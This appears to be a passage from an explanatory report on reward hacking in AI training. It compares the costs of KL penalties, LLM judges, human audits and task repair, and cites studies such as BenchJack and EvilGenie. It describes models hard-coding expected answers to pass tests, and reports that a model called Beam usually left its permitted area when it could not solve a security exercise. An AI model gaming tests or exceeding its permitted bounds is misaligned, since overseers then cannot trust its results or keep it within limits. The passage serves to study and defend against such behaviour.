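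Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, controls the findings and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. But its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan releases the underlying results so other researchers can examine them.

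### Comparing the costs

| Defence | Main costs |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | Slower learning, plus memory and computation for the reference model |
| LLM judge | Computation for each review, lost reward for wrongly flagged work, and updates for new hacks |
| Human audits | Expert time, needed again as the policy changes |
| Repairing tasks and tests | Engineering work, and the loss of tasks that are too hard to fix |

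A KL penalty can require a lot of extra memory and compute even when it doesn't slow learning. Beam's weights take up about 934 GiB in 16-bit format. A frozen copy for comparison would take up the same amount, and it would have to process every training output.

As training makes hacking rarer, a larger share of a judge's flags are false positives. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest passes. If 5% of passing solutions are hacks, about 30% of its flags are wrong. If hacks fall to 0.5%, about 82% are wrong. Developers might then want to remove the judge, but hacking could return without it.

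Human audits take a lot of time when developers want to show that hacks are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are hacks, they need to audit about 300 random outputs without finding one. For a limit of 0.1%, they need to audit about 3,000. At 15 minutes per audit, the 1% limit takes 75 hours of work and the 0.1% limit takes 750. The result applies only to the policy that produced those outputs.

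### When is it better to repair the task?

If developers can close a loophole completely, doing so is usually more cost-effective than detecting each use of it. For instance, running tests in a separate environment blocks many ways of tampering without penalising honest solutions, and it doesn't rely on a judge to recognise each new version of the hack.

AI can help find the loopholes. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws from past reward hacks. They turned these into a checklist for benchmark designers and built BenchJack, a system in which coding agents search benchmarks for ways to cheat. Developers could search training tasks the same way before using them.

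Adding more tests may help less than using an LLM judge. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to detect reward hacking on programming problems. An LLM judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. A judge can detect that code just lists the expected answers, whereas extra tests reveal this only if the code fails them.

Repairs are also harder when developers can't write a program that defines success. Reflection could isolate its coding tests, but it had no equivalent fix for judging whether a conversation was helpful, so it kept paying for human labels.

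Repairing training tasks also doesn't remove loopholes from the tasks users later give the model. Beam stayed within the permitted area when it could solve the security exercise there, but usually left that area when it couldn't. Removing impossible tasks from training wouldn't by itself teach a model to report when it can't finish a task honestly.
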